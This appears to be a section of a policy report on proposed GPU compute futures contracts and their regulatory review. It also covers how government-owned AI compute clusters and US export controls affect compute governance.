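The gap between a price agreed in advance and the price people expect is called the risk premium. A neocloud with loan payments to meet might prefer a guaranteed $2.40 an hour next year to an uncertain rent that averages $2.50. The $2.40 would then be 10 cents too low as a forecast. If start-ups afraid of a shortage were keener to lock in a price than neoclouds were, the advance price might be $2.60, which would be 10 cents too high.

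Electricity markets have a long record of such premiums. *AI Token Futures Market* borrows Bessembinder and Lemmon's model, in which the premium depends on how much demand varies and how lopsided price movements are. Power prices have jumped to more than 100 times their normal level but cannot fall nearly as far, so buyers pay extra for protection against spikes. The paper predicts that AI prices will develop the same pattern. GPU rents do not show it yet, because providers seldom change posted prices and instead turn customers away when capacity runs short. Measuring the premium would take years of comparing futures prices with the rents that followed, and compute has no such history.

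### Futures on something nobody can store

For a good that traders can store, today's price limits how high the futures price can go. Suppose oil costs $70 a barrel today and a contract for delivery in six months trades at $80. In a trade called cash and carry, a trader buys a barrel now, pays $1.75 in interest and $3 for storage, and sells the contract. The total cost is $74.75, so the trader makes $5.25 whatever happens to the oil price. Other traders do the same until the profit disappears.

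Nobody can buy a GPU-hour in January and deliver it in July, so the usual link between spot and futures prices does not hold. *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (Chmiel, 2026) describes a working paper that reaches this conclusion from GPU price data. In that analysis, a compute futures price is the expected rent plus a risk premium, and a long rental agreement may cap it.

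One-year lease prices set a loose upper limit on futures prices. If one-year leases cost $2.40 per chip-hour and the next twelve monthly futures average $3.00, a trader can lease 100 chips, sell the futures and rent the chips out by the hour. If customers rented the chips for every hour, the trader would lock in 60 cents per chip-hour, or about $526,000 over the year. But if customers used the chips only 80% of the time and the index stayed at $3.00, the chips would bring in an average of $2.40 for each hour of the lease and the trader would only break even. There is no matching lower limit, because to profit from cheap futures, a trader would have to promise chips for a year and then find them month by month, which was impossible when on-demand H100s sold out in early 2026.

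*A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) accounts for chips becoming obsolete on a known schedule and for the risk that the provider fails. A low price for a lease starting in two years could therefore reflect expectations of better chips or weak demand for AI, or doubts about the provider.

Because compute cannot be stored, compute futures could contain more information about the future than oil futures do, as long as enough well-informed people traded them. Oil futures mostly follow today's oil price because traders can store oil and sell it later. If traders expected a chip shortage next July, the July price for compute could rise to $4 while the January price stayed at $2.50.

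### The planned contracts

CME Group, which runs several of the largest US futures exchanges, has the most detailed plan. It announced the contracts in May 2026 with Silicon Data, a price-data company backed by the trading firm DRW. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets out one contract on the H100 and one on the B200:

- Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours.
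- Traders quote prices in dollars and cents per GPU-hour, so a one-cent move is worth $7.30.
- The exchange would list a contract for each of the next 36 months.
- Trading in each contract ends on the last business day of its month.
- Settlement is in cash, so no one delivers any compute.

The 730 hours represent one chip running non-stop for an average month (365 ÷ 12 × 24), according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that the May announcement included a standard unit for converting other chips into H100-hours. The final contracts each name one chip instead, which avoids arguments about conversion rates but suits users of other chips less well.

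Suppose a start-up needs 64 H100s next June and buys 64 June contracts at $2.80. If the contracts settle at $3.50, the start-up receives 70 cents on each of 46,720 GPU-hours, or about $32,700. If its provider also charges $3.50, the start-up's net cost is $2.80 an hour. If the provider charges $3.90, the net cost is $3.20.

The mismatch between an index and a customer's own price is called basis risk, and it is likely to be large for compute. Chmiel gives the example of a company that rents H200s in one region and hedges with an H100 or B200 index that averages prices from other places and terms. Even the same chip performs differently from one provider to another. Transformer, a publication about AI, cites research by Silicon Data in which the performance of rented Nvidia GPUs varied by as much as 38%.

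A cash payment is also little use to a customer who cannot find GPUs. SemiAnalysis' composite H100 index barely moved when on-demand machines sold out in early 2026, so a start-up that had bought futures on an index like it would have received little or nothing and still had no GPUs to rent.

Other exchanges have chosen different indices. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) has a deal with the price-data company Ornn, according to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*. Chmiel describes a planned ICE contract on the NATIVX COIL index, which adjusts computing capacity for energy use. Architect Financial Technologies plans futures on an index from Compute Desk. That index uses private rental deals and adjusts them for equipment and location. Architect also plans to let traders exchange a futures position for actual computing capacity, which would help during a shortage, when a dollar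 payment may not be enough to secure capacity. Li and colleagues report that Nodal Exchange announced a contract on a Compute Desk index in September.

Kalshi, an exchange best known for prediction markets, already publishes forward curves for Nvidia GPU rents. The curves are reference data and cannot be traded, but Kalshi says customers can trade related GPU contracts. Prediction-market prices are fairly easy to read as forecasts. If a contract pays $1 when H100 rents end the month above $3, and it trades at 40 cents, the implied chance of that outcome is roughly 40%. With few traders, however, one large order can move that figure a lot.

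Kelly Littlepage, who founded the trading firm OneChronos, does not think standard contracts suit compute, saying that it "fails every measure of being a commodity." Littlepage has a commercial reason to say so, because the firm wants approval for a marketplace that matches individual orders with different requirements.

### The delay in Washington

CME did not start trading on 5 October 2026 as planned. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, had opened a consultation before that date. An exchange can certify that a new contract meets the rules or ask the CFTC to approve it. Either way, it may list only contracts that traders cannot easily manipulate. Under CFTC guidance, the settlement price of a cash-settled contract should be reliable, public and timely, and should come from a liquid market.

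The CFTC's preliminary view, in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), is that compute may not meet these conditions. It noted that buyers and sellers negotiate most prices privately, that a few large companies may have a lot of pricing power, and that prices vary widely between providers, regions and types of contract. The law firm Willkie (2026) says a market consistent with CFTC rules would probably need a standard definition of compute, both for the index and for any capacity transferred.

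The CFTC has asked whether it should allow a contract that settles on data it cannot observe or verify. A compute provider might trade futures and also supply prices for the index they settle on. If a provider held 20,000 contracts that gain when the index rises, and raised its own posted rate enough to lift the index by 5 cents, it would make $730,000 (20,000 × 730 × $0.05), even if it rented few machines at the new rate.

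Some ways of distorting an index are hard to detect. David Wender, a former trader who works on valuing compute, told Transformer that a provider could report a high GPU price while secretly discounting storage for the same customer. The customer's total bill would fall, but the published GPU price would still support the value of the provider's machines. Kristin Johnson, a former CFTC commissioner, said that the regulator has no authority over the technology firms that would produce these prices. But the CFTC has long dealt with electricity, which traders also cannot store in bulk, so that alone should not rule compute out.

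*CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, complained in August about the length of the review, given that Kalshi already offered a similar product. *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell) reported that CME would not have approval by early October. The law firm Baker Botts gives 20 October as the deadline for comments on the consultation. By 29 October the CFTC had received more than 100 responses, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026).

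CME had not announced a launch by early December 2026, although in mid-November its website still listed one for "later this year", pending review. The CFTC seems open to the idea. PYMNTS's *CFTC Prepares to Draft Rules for Trading Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) reports that its chairman, Michael Selig, called the request "the first step toward establishing clear rules of the road". The Block's *CFTC backs blockchain-based derivatives infrastructure as Backpack, tZERO win approvals* (2026) reports that Selig was the only sitting commissioner in mid-November, with two nominees awaiting Senate hearings. If the CFTC decides to write new rules before any launch, trading could be many months away.

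### What a rental index leaves out

CME's contracts would be based on prices from a narrow part of the compute market. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* describes the two indices as hourly on-demand rental prices at neoclouds, excluding hyperscalers. CME Group (2026) still names hyperscalers among the companies that could use the futures to lock in their costs.

Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The other 29% includes machines owned by neoclouds, Chinese companies, governments and AI labs. If a tenth of that 29% were on-demand capacity at neoclouds, the indices would cover about 3% of the world's compute. The true share may well be smaller, because neoclouds rent out most of their machines on long contracts.

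A thin market can still give an accurate price if owners can easily switch between using their chips and renting them out. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) relies on this reasoning. A cloud company that also develops AI divides its chips between its own work and its customers', and it should keep a chip-hour for itself only if that hour is worth more than the rent. The rental price then equals the value of the last hour it uses internally, which the study sets at $2.40, a spot price for the H100.

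The argument works best for companies such as Google that run a cloud business alongside their own AI work. It works less well for a company that has no rental customers and would need months to find some. It also applies only to the last hour of compute, and earlier hours could be worth far more.

Estimates of the whole market's value depend heavily on the price used. The CFTC quotes the economist Federico Bandi, who values the output of the compute installed at the end of 2025 at $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year. At October 2025's one-year rent of $1.70 an hour, Epoch AI's 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents would bring in $180 billion to $240 billion if they ran all year. Each would have to rent for $9 to $12 an hour to reach Bandi's top figure, though he may count the chips differently. Owners also could not rent out all that compute at today's price, because so much new supply would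 push rents down.

Long-term offtake contracts are the largest gap in rental price data. Harrison accepts that no index will reflect every deal, but argues that a hedge against some of the volatility is still worth having. That is a good argument for a neocloud renting out machines by the month, but it is less help to someone forecasting AI investment, because the biggest buyers' decisions affect the index only by changing the supply left for others.

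Including subsidised pools would make the index a worse measure of the commercial price. In the price model from the previous section, a government reserves 5 of 100 units and gives them away, and the commercial price settles at $2.81. An average that counted the free units at zero would be $2.67, and it would fall further below the commercial price as the government gave away more. Leaving the pools out avoids this, but the index then does not reflect the demand inside them.

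The indices also leave out much capacity outside the United States. CME's notice specifies a chip but no region, so a trader in Mumbai or Frankfurt cannot tell from it how much local rents count. US export rules keep the H100 and B200 out of China's legal market, so neither index reflects rents on the chips that Chinese companies can buy. India's tendered rates apply only to users the government approves.

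### Different causes behind the same price

Even a perfect commercial index would not show why a price had changed. In the model, customers want 140 − 16P million GPU-hours a month at price P, which starts at $2.50. The table compares four changes, with supply otherwise fixed. Quantities are in millions of GPU-hours a month.

| What happens | Price | Commercial use | Public use | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
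| Nothing | $2.50 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Commercial demand grows by 5 | $2.81 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A state withdraws 5 existing units for new users | $2.81 | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| A state builds 5 new units for new users | $2.50 | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| A state builds 5 new units for users who would have paid | $2.19 | 100 | 5 | 105 |

The second and third rows have the same price, because 145 − 16P = 100 and 140 − 16P = 95 have the same solution. An investor who saw rents rise from $2.50 to $2.81 could not tell from the price alone whether companies wanted more AI or a government programme had taken machines off the market. If the cause was growing demand, and demand grew by another 5 the next month, the price would reach $3.13. If the cause was a single government programme, the price would stay at $2.81, or fall back to $2.50 if the programme closed and returned its machines to the market.

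In the fourth row, public capacity grows by 5 units and the index does not move. Researchers who had no compute now have some, and the world is running 5% more AI work, but a forecaster who tracked only the price would report no change. The price is even more misleading in the last row, where paying customers move to a new free cluster and rents fall by 12%. A forecaster could mistake this for an AI slump, although use grew that month.

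Monthly sales figures would distinguish the second row, where providers still sell 100 units, from the third, where they sell 95. To identify the last two rows, forecasters would also need to know how much capacity the government had added. The CFTC has asked how futures trading might change what providers disclose about their utilisation and committed capacity. Those figures would probably help forecasters more than another price index.

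When a state withdraws machines from the rental market, rents rise, and forecasters can mistake the rise for growth in AI demand. Sovereign programmes are still too small to cause much of this confusion worldwide, but they could within one region. Rents also rise when an AI company stops renting out part of a data centre and uses it for training, but a forecaster would be right to treat that rise as a sign of AI demand.

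### Forecasts built from quantities

Another way to forecast compute is to count what suppliers are making and building. Chip sales are the most useful count for the next few months. Nvidia's data-centre sales in the two quarters to October 2026 came to $196.6 billion. If Nvidia's products make up three-fifths of the $50 billion that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs, those sales would equip about 6.6 gigawatts. That is 3.1 million GB300s at 480 to the megawatt, equivalent to nearly 8 million H100s.

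Epoch AI expected the world's stock of 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents to double or triple during 2026. One company's sales over half a year equalled half to two-thirds of that stock, so a doubling looks likely once the other half-year and the other chipmakers are added, but this calculation cannot confirm a tripling. The sales figure also includes chips that customers have paid for but not yet switched on.

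Factory capacity allows slightly longer-range forecasts. Barczentewicz cites forecasts that AI chips will take 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2027, up from 60%. If total output stayed the same, the number of AI wafers could grow by only 43%. Any faster growth in compute would have to come from new production lines, other factories or better chip designs.

Forecasters can know data-centre power years ahead because grid connections and power stations take so long to build. But power is a poor guide to compute until someone chooses the chips. At today's ratio of compute to power, Abu Dhabi's planned 5-gigawatt campus would hold the equivalent of 6 million H100s. Epoch AI's very rough estimate for the finished campus is 20 million, so more than two-thirds of that compute depends on chips being much more efficient by 2030.

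Counts of chips or megawatts cannot be used to forecast rents without a forecast of demand. Suppose commercial supply in the model grows from 100 to 120 units, as forecast. If demand does not change, the price halves to $1.25. If demand grows by 30 units, the price rises to $3.13. Rama Cont, a mathematician at Oxford who advises central banks on financial risk, told Transformer that lenders to data centres are extrapolating the current trend in demand, and that someone will pay if the trend breaks. His example of what might break it is an AI model that needs far less compute, as one from the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to in January 2025.

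| Evidence | How far ahead | What it measures best | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental index | None | Scarcity in short-term rentals | Private deals, sold-out machines |
| Forward curve or futures | Up to three years | What traders expect to pay | Risk premium, few traders |
| Chip sales and factory capacity | Months to two years | New supply | Chips waiting for power |
| Data-centre power | Two to five years | The upper limit on supply | Cancelled sites, unknown chips |

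### Discounting announced sovereign capacity

Adding up the quantities in government announcements gives a very poor forecast, because the total leaves out how much is due by a given date, how likely it is to arrive on time, how much someone else has already counted, and who will be allowed to use it.

The table does this for three programmes, leaving out the chance of delay. The second column gives the capacity of a project's first phase, where it has one, and for Canada the capacity that the government's own money would buy. The third column assumes that the Emirati company G42's reported one-fifth share of the UAE's chip imports also applies to the campus.

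| Programme | Announced | First phase or funded | Under national control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5,000 MW | 200 MW | 40 MW |
| Humain, with Nvidia | 500 MW | 38 MW | 38 MW |
| Canada | 500 MW | under 30 MW | under 30 MW |
| Total | 6,000 MW | about 270 MW | about 110 MW |

At today's chip ratio, the announced total would equal 7.2 million H100s, about half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The first phases equal about 320,000 H100s. A forecast of world supply should use the second column, since chips in Abu Dhabi add to it whoever rents them. A forecast of how much compute Emirati or Canadian users can count on should use the third. Both should add later phases once there is evidence for them, such as construction, signed power contracts or export licences.

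Chips that a government has bought can still sit idle while they wait for electricity. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* values this delay at the rent the chips could have earned elsewhere. By that measure, leaving 10,000 H100s idle for six months costs $105 million at $2.40 per chip-hour. The chips already appear in Nvidia's sales but add nothing to the supply of GPU-hours until they run, so a forecast that relies on sales counts them too early.

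Double counting is easy to miss because each announcement may be accurate. The 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi can appear in the plans of the UAE, OpenAI and Oracle. GPUs in India's pool belong to cloud companies that also report them as their own. The simplest remedy is to count machines by location and owner, as Epoch AI's datasets do, and use announcements only to decide where to look.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

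Most forecasts of compute are too recent to check properly, but several have reached a date at which someone can compare them with events.

| Forecast | Made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| H100 rents will keep falling as better chips arrive | Common view until late 2025 | One-year rents rose 38% from October 2025 to March 2026 |
| Rents are more likely to rise than fall (SemiAnalysis) | April 2026 | Right for about half a year; B300 and GB300 contract rents fell 10% in November |
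| CME will list compute futures on 5 October | August 2026 | No launch by early December |
| Up to five European AI gigafactories | 2025 | Still plans |
| India will build a pool of 10,000 or more GPUs | March 2024 | Over 38,000 offered by February 2026, about 7,400 in use that March |

The price forecasts got the direction right for a time, then failed to predict a reversal. The common view that the H100 would keep losing value was reasonable, since chips lose value as better ones appear. A futures market might not have done better, because if most traders had shared this view, the forward curve in October 2025 would also have sloped downwards.

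News coverage of CME's plan is a small example of why launch dates should be treated as uncertain. The headline of Dina (2026), *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, stated the date as a fact, although CME had said that the launch depended on regulatory review.

India's pool is the most useful case for forecasting sovereign capacity. It grew to nearly four times the government's target, so a forecaster who had lowered the announced figure to allow for delay would have been far too low. But users were running fewer GPUs than the original target, and a forecaster who had lowered it to allow for limited access would have come close to the number in use. This comparison is possible only because a count of the GPUs in use reached the press, and few other governments release the figures needed to make it.

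## What sovereign compute means for compute governance

Regulators need some of the same figures as forecasters, above all how many chips each country is running and who uses them. Compute governance is the use of chips and data centres by governments to monitor, allocate or restrict AI development. Its best-known defence, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), argues that compute is easier to control than the other main inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, but two customers cannot use the same chip at the same time.

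Sastry and colleagues think regulating how people use a product, as most industries do, would not be enough for the most powerful AI models. Running one copy of a trained model takes little compute, so regulators could not find every copy, and thieves could steal a model and run it elsewhere. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which are much harder to hide. Five of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI, and the group disagreed widely about which controls would be desirable.

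Sovereign programmes are already a kind of compute governance, since a government that gives GPU-hours to universities is steering AI development. But they also give states control of computing hardware, and other governments cannot regulate a state as they would a company.

### How state ownership affects the four properties

Sastry and colleagues' case rests on four properties of compute: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and few companies supply it.

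Large clusters are detectable because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before networking, storage and cooling. Civilian public clusters are even easier to find because governments announce them, often years before they open. Military clusters can be harder to find, because a state issues the building permits and often controls the grid connections that would reveal a private cluster, so it can hide its own. Richardson and colleagues note that their data has gaps, especially for China, because some governments deliberately underreport their supercomputers.

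Dispersed programmes tend to have smaller clusters, which are harder to spot. Britain's Isambard-AI, for example, would draw an estimated 7 megawatts and look like many other data centres from outside. Finding the building also does not reveal which models run there. Learning that requires the operator to report what its customers do.

Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. A government with its own cluster can turn away any user without passing a law or persuading a cloud company. Other governments lose that power over the cluster. The US government can order Amazon to drop a customer in Frankfurt, but if a German public body runs the machines, there is no US company to order. It can only withhold new chips and support. Many governments pay for domestic compute because they fear being cut off, so they are unlikely to see this as a flaw.

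Officials can measure compute by counting chips and multiplying by each chip's speed. Public programmes make this easier because they usually publish their chip counts, while the large cloud companies keep theirs secret. The programmes' records of use are weaker. British operators, for example, log how many chips a job reserves but not how much computation it performs. From reservation records alone, a regulator could calculate that an Indian start-up that reserved 4,096 H100s for six months performed at most about 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations, but could not tell whether the true total was less than half that.

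Of the properties that make compute governable, sovereign programmes affect the concentration of supply least. TSMC's most advanced chips depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Governments buy chips from the same supply chain as everyone else, so companies with few or no competitors can still refuse to sell. Sovereign programmes do spread ownership of the chips more widely, though a few American companies still hold most of them.

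Sastry and colleagues warn that strict controls give countries a reason to build their own supply chains. This would take a long time, since the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

### Which public clusters are large enough to matter

Spreading compute over more countries undermines a common rule only if some of the new clusters can do what the rule restricts. For large models, the rule might start at the common threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usually used for training, and training might achieve 40% of that. The time a cluster needs is then

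time in seconds = operations ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4).

The table applies this to several clusters, measured in H100 equivalents, assuming that each whole cluster works on one model. It includes Colossus 1, a private data centre, for comparison.

| Cluster | H100 equivalents | Time for 10²⁵ | Time for 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI's block in India | 4,096 | 71 days | 23 months |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,000 | 58 days | 19 months |
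| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 12 days | 4 months |
| Humain, first phase, Saudi Arabia | 45,000 | 6 days | 2 months |
| Colossus 1, United States | 300,000 | 23 hours | 10 days |

Sovereign programmes hold a small share of the world's AI compute, but each public cluster in the table could pass 10²⁵ operations within three months. A rule that set its threshold there and exempted public machines would therefore have a large gap. Only JUPITER and Humain could reach 10²⁶ within half a year, and one user rarely gets all the chips on a shared research machine for that long.

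Some programmes' rationing rules already limit training. Even with H100s running at full speed, the UK's cap of 1 million GPU-hours per start-up allows only 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, little more than a third of the threshold. A start-up could cross it only by combining several awards or adding compute from elsewhere. India sets no comparable limit for its foundation-model companies. Sarvam would have performed about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations if it had used its 18 million GPU-hours on a single model.

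Thresholds like these become less effective over time, because better algorithms achieve more with the same number of operations. They also miss specialised models that need little compute but could be dangerous, such as some for military use. Sastry and colleagues still recommend exempting small-scale compute from controls, to protect privacy and ordinary users. On that view, universities with 112 chips each pose no problem for compute governance, however many there are.

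### The state as owner and regulator

A government that owns a cluster has to regulate itself, and several governments also have a financial interest in the cluster's users. The UK holds shares, and India reportedly holds convertible debt. A British or Indian regulator that halted a training run for safety reasons might reduce the value of the government's own investment and embarrass the minister who announced it.

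Owning compute also gives a government power over its own citizens. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the main risks of compute governance. A ministry that hands out GPU-hours could favour its allies or turn down a research group that criticises it, and a rejected applicant would struggle to prove this when the official reason is a low score.

Spreading compute across more owners and countries also makes it harder to agree on and enforce common rules. Suppose that developers can move to whichever country is most lenient, and that each government independently has a 90% chance of enforcing a rule properly. The chance that all of them do so is 73% with three governments and 35% with ten. This overstates the problem, however, because a lenient country attracts developers only if it has enough chips, and few countries with government-backed AI projects do.

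Public clusters, however, are easier to regulate than commercial clouds in some ways. There are few large ones, and users have to identify themselves and describe their projects before they start. India publishes a register of them. A government can also impose conditions without new legislation by writing them into the user agreement. It could require anyone who plans to use more than 10²⁴ operations to report the run in advance and let an outside body test the model. Most applicants would probably accept this in return for free compute. The expert panels that choose projects already read the proposals, but they judge scientific merit and commercial promise, so they would need members who can judge safety.

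The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies her principles to AI and treats the American NAIRR and Europe's EuroHPC as examples of pooled compute. The principles include clear rules on who may use the resource, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that increase with the seriousness of the offence. Public compute programmes do well on the first. They do worse on the principle that users should help write the rules, which governments set in the case of EuroHPC, for example. Garrido-Merchán considers this principle the sharpest difference between a commons and a regulator.

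The more practical remedy is to have large training runs checked by a body that neither funds nor operates the cluster and can publish its findings without a minister's approval. This would still not cover defence clusters, which governments are likely to exempt.

### Which governance tools depend on price

Free public compute mainly weakens governance tools that work by changing the price of compute. It has less effect on those that rely on monitoring, permission, counting or inspection.

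| Tool | Depends on price? | Effect on a free public cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on GPU-hours | Yes | Users pay nothing, so they have no reason to cut back |
| Discount for safer uses | Yes | No discount left to give, though officials can award more hours |
| Monitoring of rents and sales | Yes | Free hours appear in neither |
| Licence for chips or training runs | No | Works if someone other than the owner grants it |
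| Reporting duty | No | Easy, because the programme already has records of its users |
| Training threshold | No | Works, but reserved hours give only a maximum |
| Inspection | No | Works at home, but foreign inspectors need the state's consent |

A tax would be a weak tool even in the commercial market. In the price model from the earlier sections, providers sell 100 million GPU-hours a month at $2.50 each. If the government taxes providers $0.50 per GPU-hour and they cannot change their capacity, customers still pay $2.50, providers keep $2.00 and compute use does not fall. Over a year or two, providers would build less. If supply changes by 16 million GPU-hours a month for each dollar change in what providers keep, the price settles at $2.75 and use falls to 96 million.

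Users of a free public pool would not pay the tax, and taxing the pool itself would only move money between the government's own accounts. More commercial customers would also apply for free compute, because it would save them $2.75 per GPU-hour instead of $2.50.

Monitoring has a similar weakness. A regulator that looks for large training runs by watching for customers who suddenly rent tens of thousands of GPUs would miss a run on a public cluster unless it also had the programme's allocation records. The loss is small, though, because the largest AI developers do much of their work on their own chips or under private contracts, where rental data is just as uninformative. Licences, reporting duties and thresholds apply to both public and private compute, so they are better suited to a market with many state owners.

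### American control over chips

The United States can influence nearly every sovereign programme outside China because those programmes use American-designed chips. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to China and certain other countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended the licence requirement worldwide. The government never enforced the rule, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it.

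The formal withdrawal came in November 2026 as part of a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The rule targets companies based in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China and Russia. These companies cannot freely import advanced American chips, but they could rent them in other countries. The bureau's press statement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the change as bringing remote access into line with the rules on physical shipments. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.

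Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide these companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 H100s. At the speeds assumed above, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the limit is low enough to cover a good deal of work besides large training runs. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

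The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre later starts to provide restricted companies with that much computing power, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it is a foreign company that had no part in importing the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that machines already installed abroad can need new American authorisation when their use changes. Data centres that already provide such service have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence. Exporters must also find out who owns the data centre's customers. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the exporter knew of a violation.

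Most public programmes will never reach the limit, because they serve domestic researchers and firms. Programmes that let suppliers sell spare capacity abroad, as India's now does, might reach it. An Indian supplier that rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company would need the US government's permission, even though the machines are in India. The same would apply to Saudi Arabia's Humain.

It is unclear whether the bureau has the legal power to do all this. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, and had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to change that. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by 22 November. The bureau's announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as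 a sign of disagreement within the government.

The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. US-based companies are exempt if their suppliers report to the bureau every month. A state-owned cluster in Brazil would need a licence for the same chips that Microsoft could install nearby without one. Governments in the five countries cannot remove this disadvantage by subsidising their sovereign programmes.

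The UAE's position is less clear. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists a new licence requirement for the UAE with an exception for preapproved entities, but the bureau's summary names only the other five countries. If Holland & Knight are right, the US government would decide which Emirati buyers could expand quickly. That would affect G42, which is reportedly to receive a fifth of the country's chip imports, more than the American companies that are to receive the rest.

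Restricted companies have often found ways around earlier controls, and the bureau says it may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing where governments tolerate this. Some host governments are already tightening their own rules. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. These disclosures would be useful to both Malaysian and American regulators.

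### Partners' pledges and the tax threat

On 15 November, the day the bureau released its rule, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the UK. In the State Department's text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories reaffirm the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies on sensitive technology and agree to set up working groups. According to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

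The San Francisco Declaration did not exempt its signatories from licensing, since the new rule singled out Singapore on the same day that Singapore signed. The declaration's main value for compute governance may be its working groups, one of which will deal with security. A common definition of a large cluster, or a shared format for reporting customers, would be more useful than its general principles. The UAE already has its own channel with the United States, a joint AI working group that first met in April, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

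The text also calls for coordinated efforts against "non-market policies and practices and their market-distorting effects". The phrase is probably aimed at China, but providing free or subsidised compute is also a non-market policy, and India, the UK and the United States all do it. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to exclusive groupings in AI. Common rules that exclude China would leave out the country with the most state-owned compute outside American influence.

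Five days after the signing, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad. He had not told White House staff about the idea, according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*, an Associated Press report. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) adds that he gave no rate or timetable, and that the power to tax belongs to Congress. It is too early to plan around the tax as policy.

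If the tax became law, it would work against the bureau's rule. The rule makes it easier for American companies than for local ones to install chips in five countries, while the tax would make it more expensive for American companies to build anywhere abroad. State-owned companies would fill some of the gap. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* reports that the threat could speed up home-grown projects in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Those projects would still need American chips, so Washington would keep its control over exports but lose some of its influence over the companies that run the machines.

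### Jurisdiction over data centres abroad

International law gives governments several grounds for applying their rules to a data centre, including authority over what happens on their soil (the territorial principle) and over their own citizens and companies abroad (the nationality principle). Richardson and colleagues suggest that governments could use data centre operators to keep records, verify what AI developers say about their compute and enforce rules. In their sample, all the investment linked to American or Chinese operators was linked to American ones in 26 countries and to Chinese ones in eight.

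The November rule instead relies on the American technology in the chips. It applies to machines abroad that have no American owner or operator, which the other two principles do not easily cover.

Several governments can claim authority over the same cluster. The sovereign AI cloud in Abu Dhabi is subject to Emirati law because of where it is, to American law because Oracle runs it, and to American export rules because its chips come from Nvidia. If it processed a German patient's records, German and EU law might also apply. Humain is a Saudi operator, so American authority over its clusters rests on the chips alone. The EU's proposed ownership requirements for its most sensitive public services would likewise exclude American operators but not American chips.

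Richardson and colleagues point out that whether a legal claim gives a government control also depends on its enforcement powers, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the states. If the US government ordered Oracle to name the users of the Abu Dhabi cluster and Emirati law forbade it, Oracle would have to break one country's law. It would probably obey whichever government could harm it more, which for most American companies is the US government.

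Sovereign compute can also give governments regulatory power they lacked. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that compute governance could help states regulate AI even if they have neither leading AI companies like those in the United States nor a market as large as the EU's. A host state could require checks when models and data arrive at a data centre on its territory. Their census in October 2023 found three large cloud regions in the UAE, none with GPUs. Three years later the country has thousands of Blackwell chips and a 1-gigawatt cluster under construction, so its government has far more to regulate. If new host states use this power, developers would have to satisfy more authorities, some of which may be stricter than the US government.

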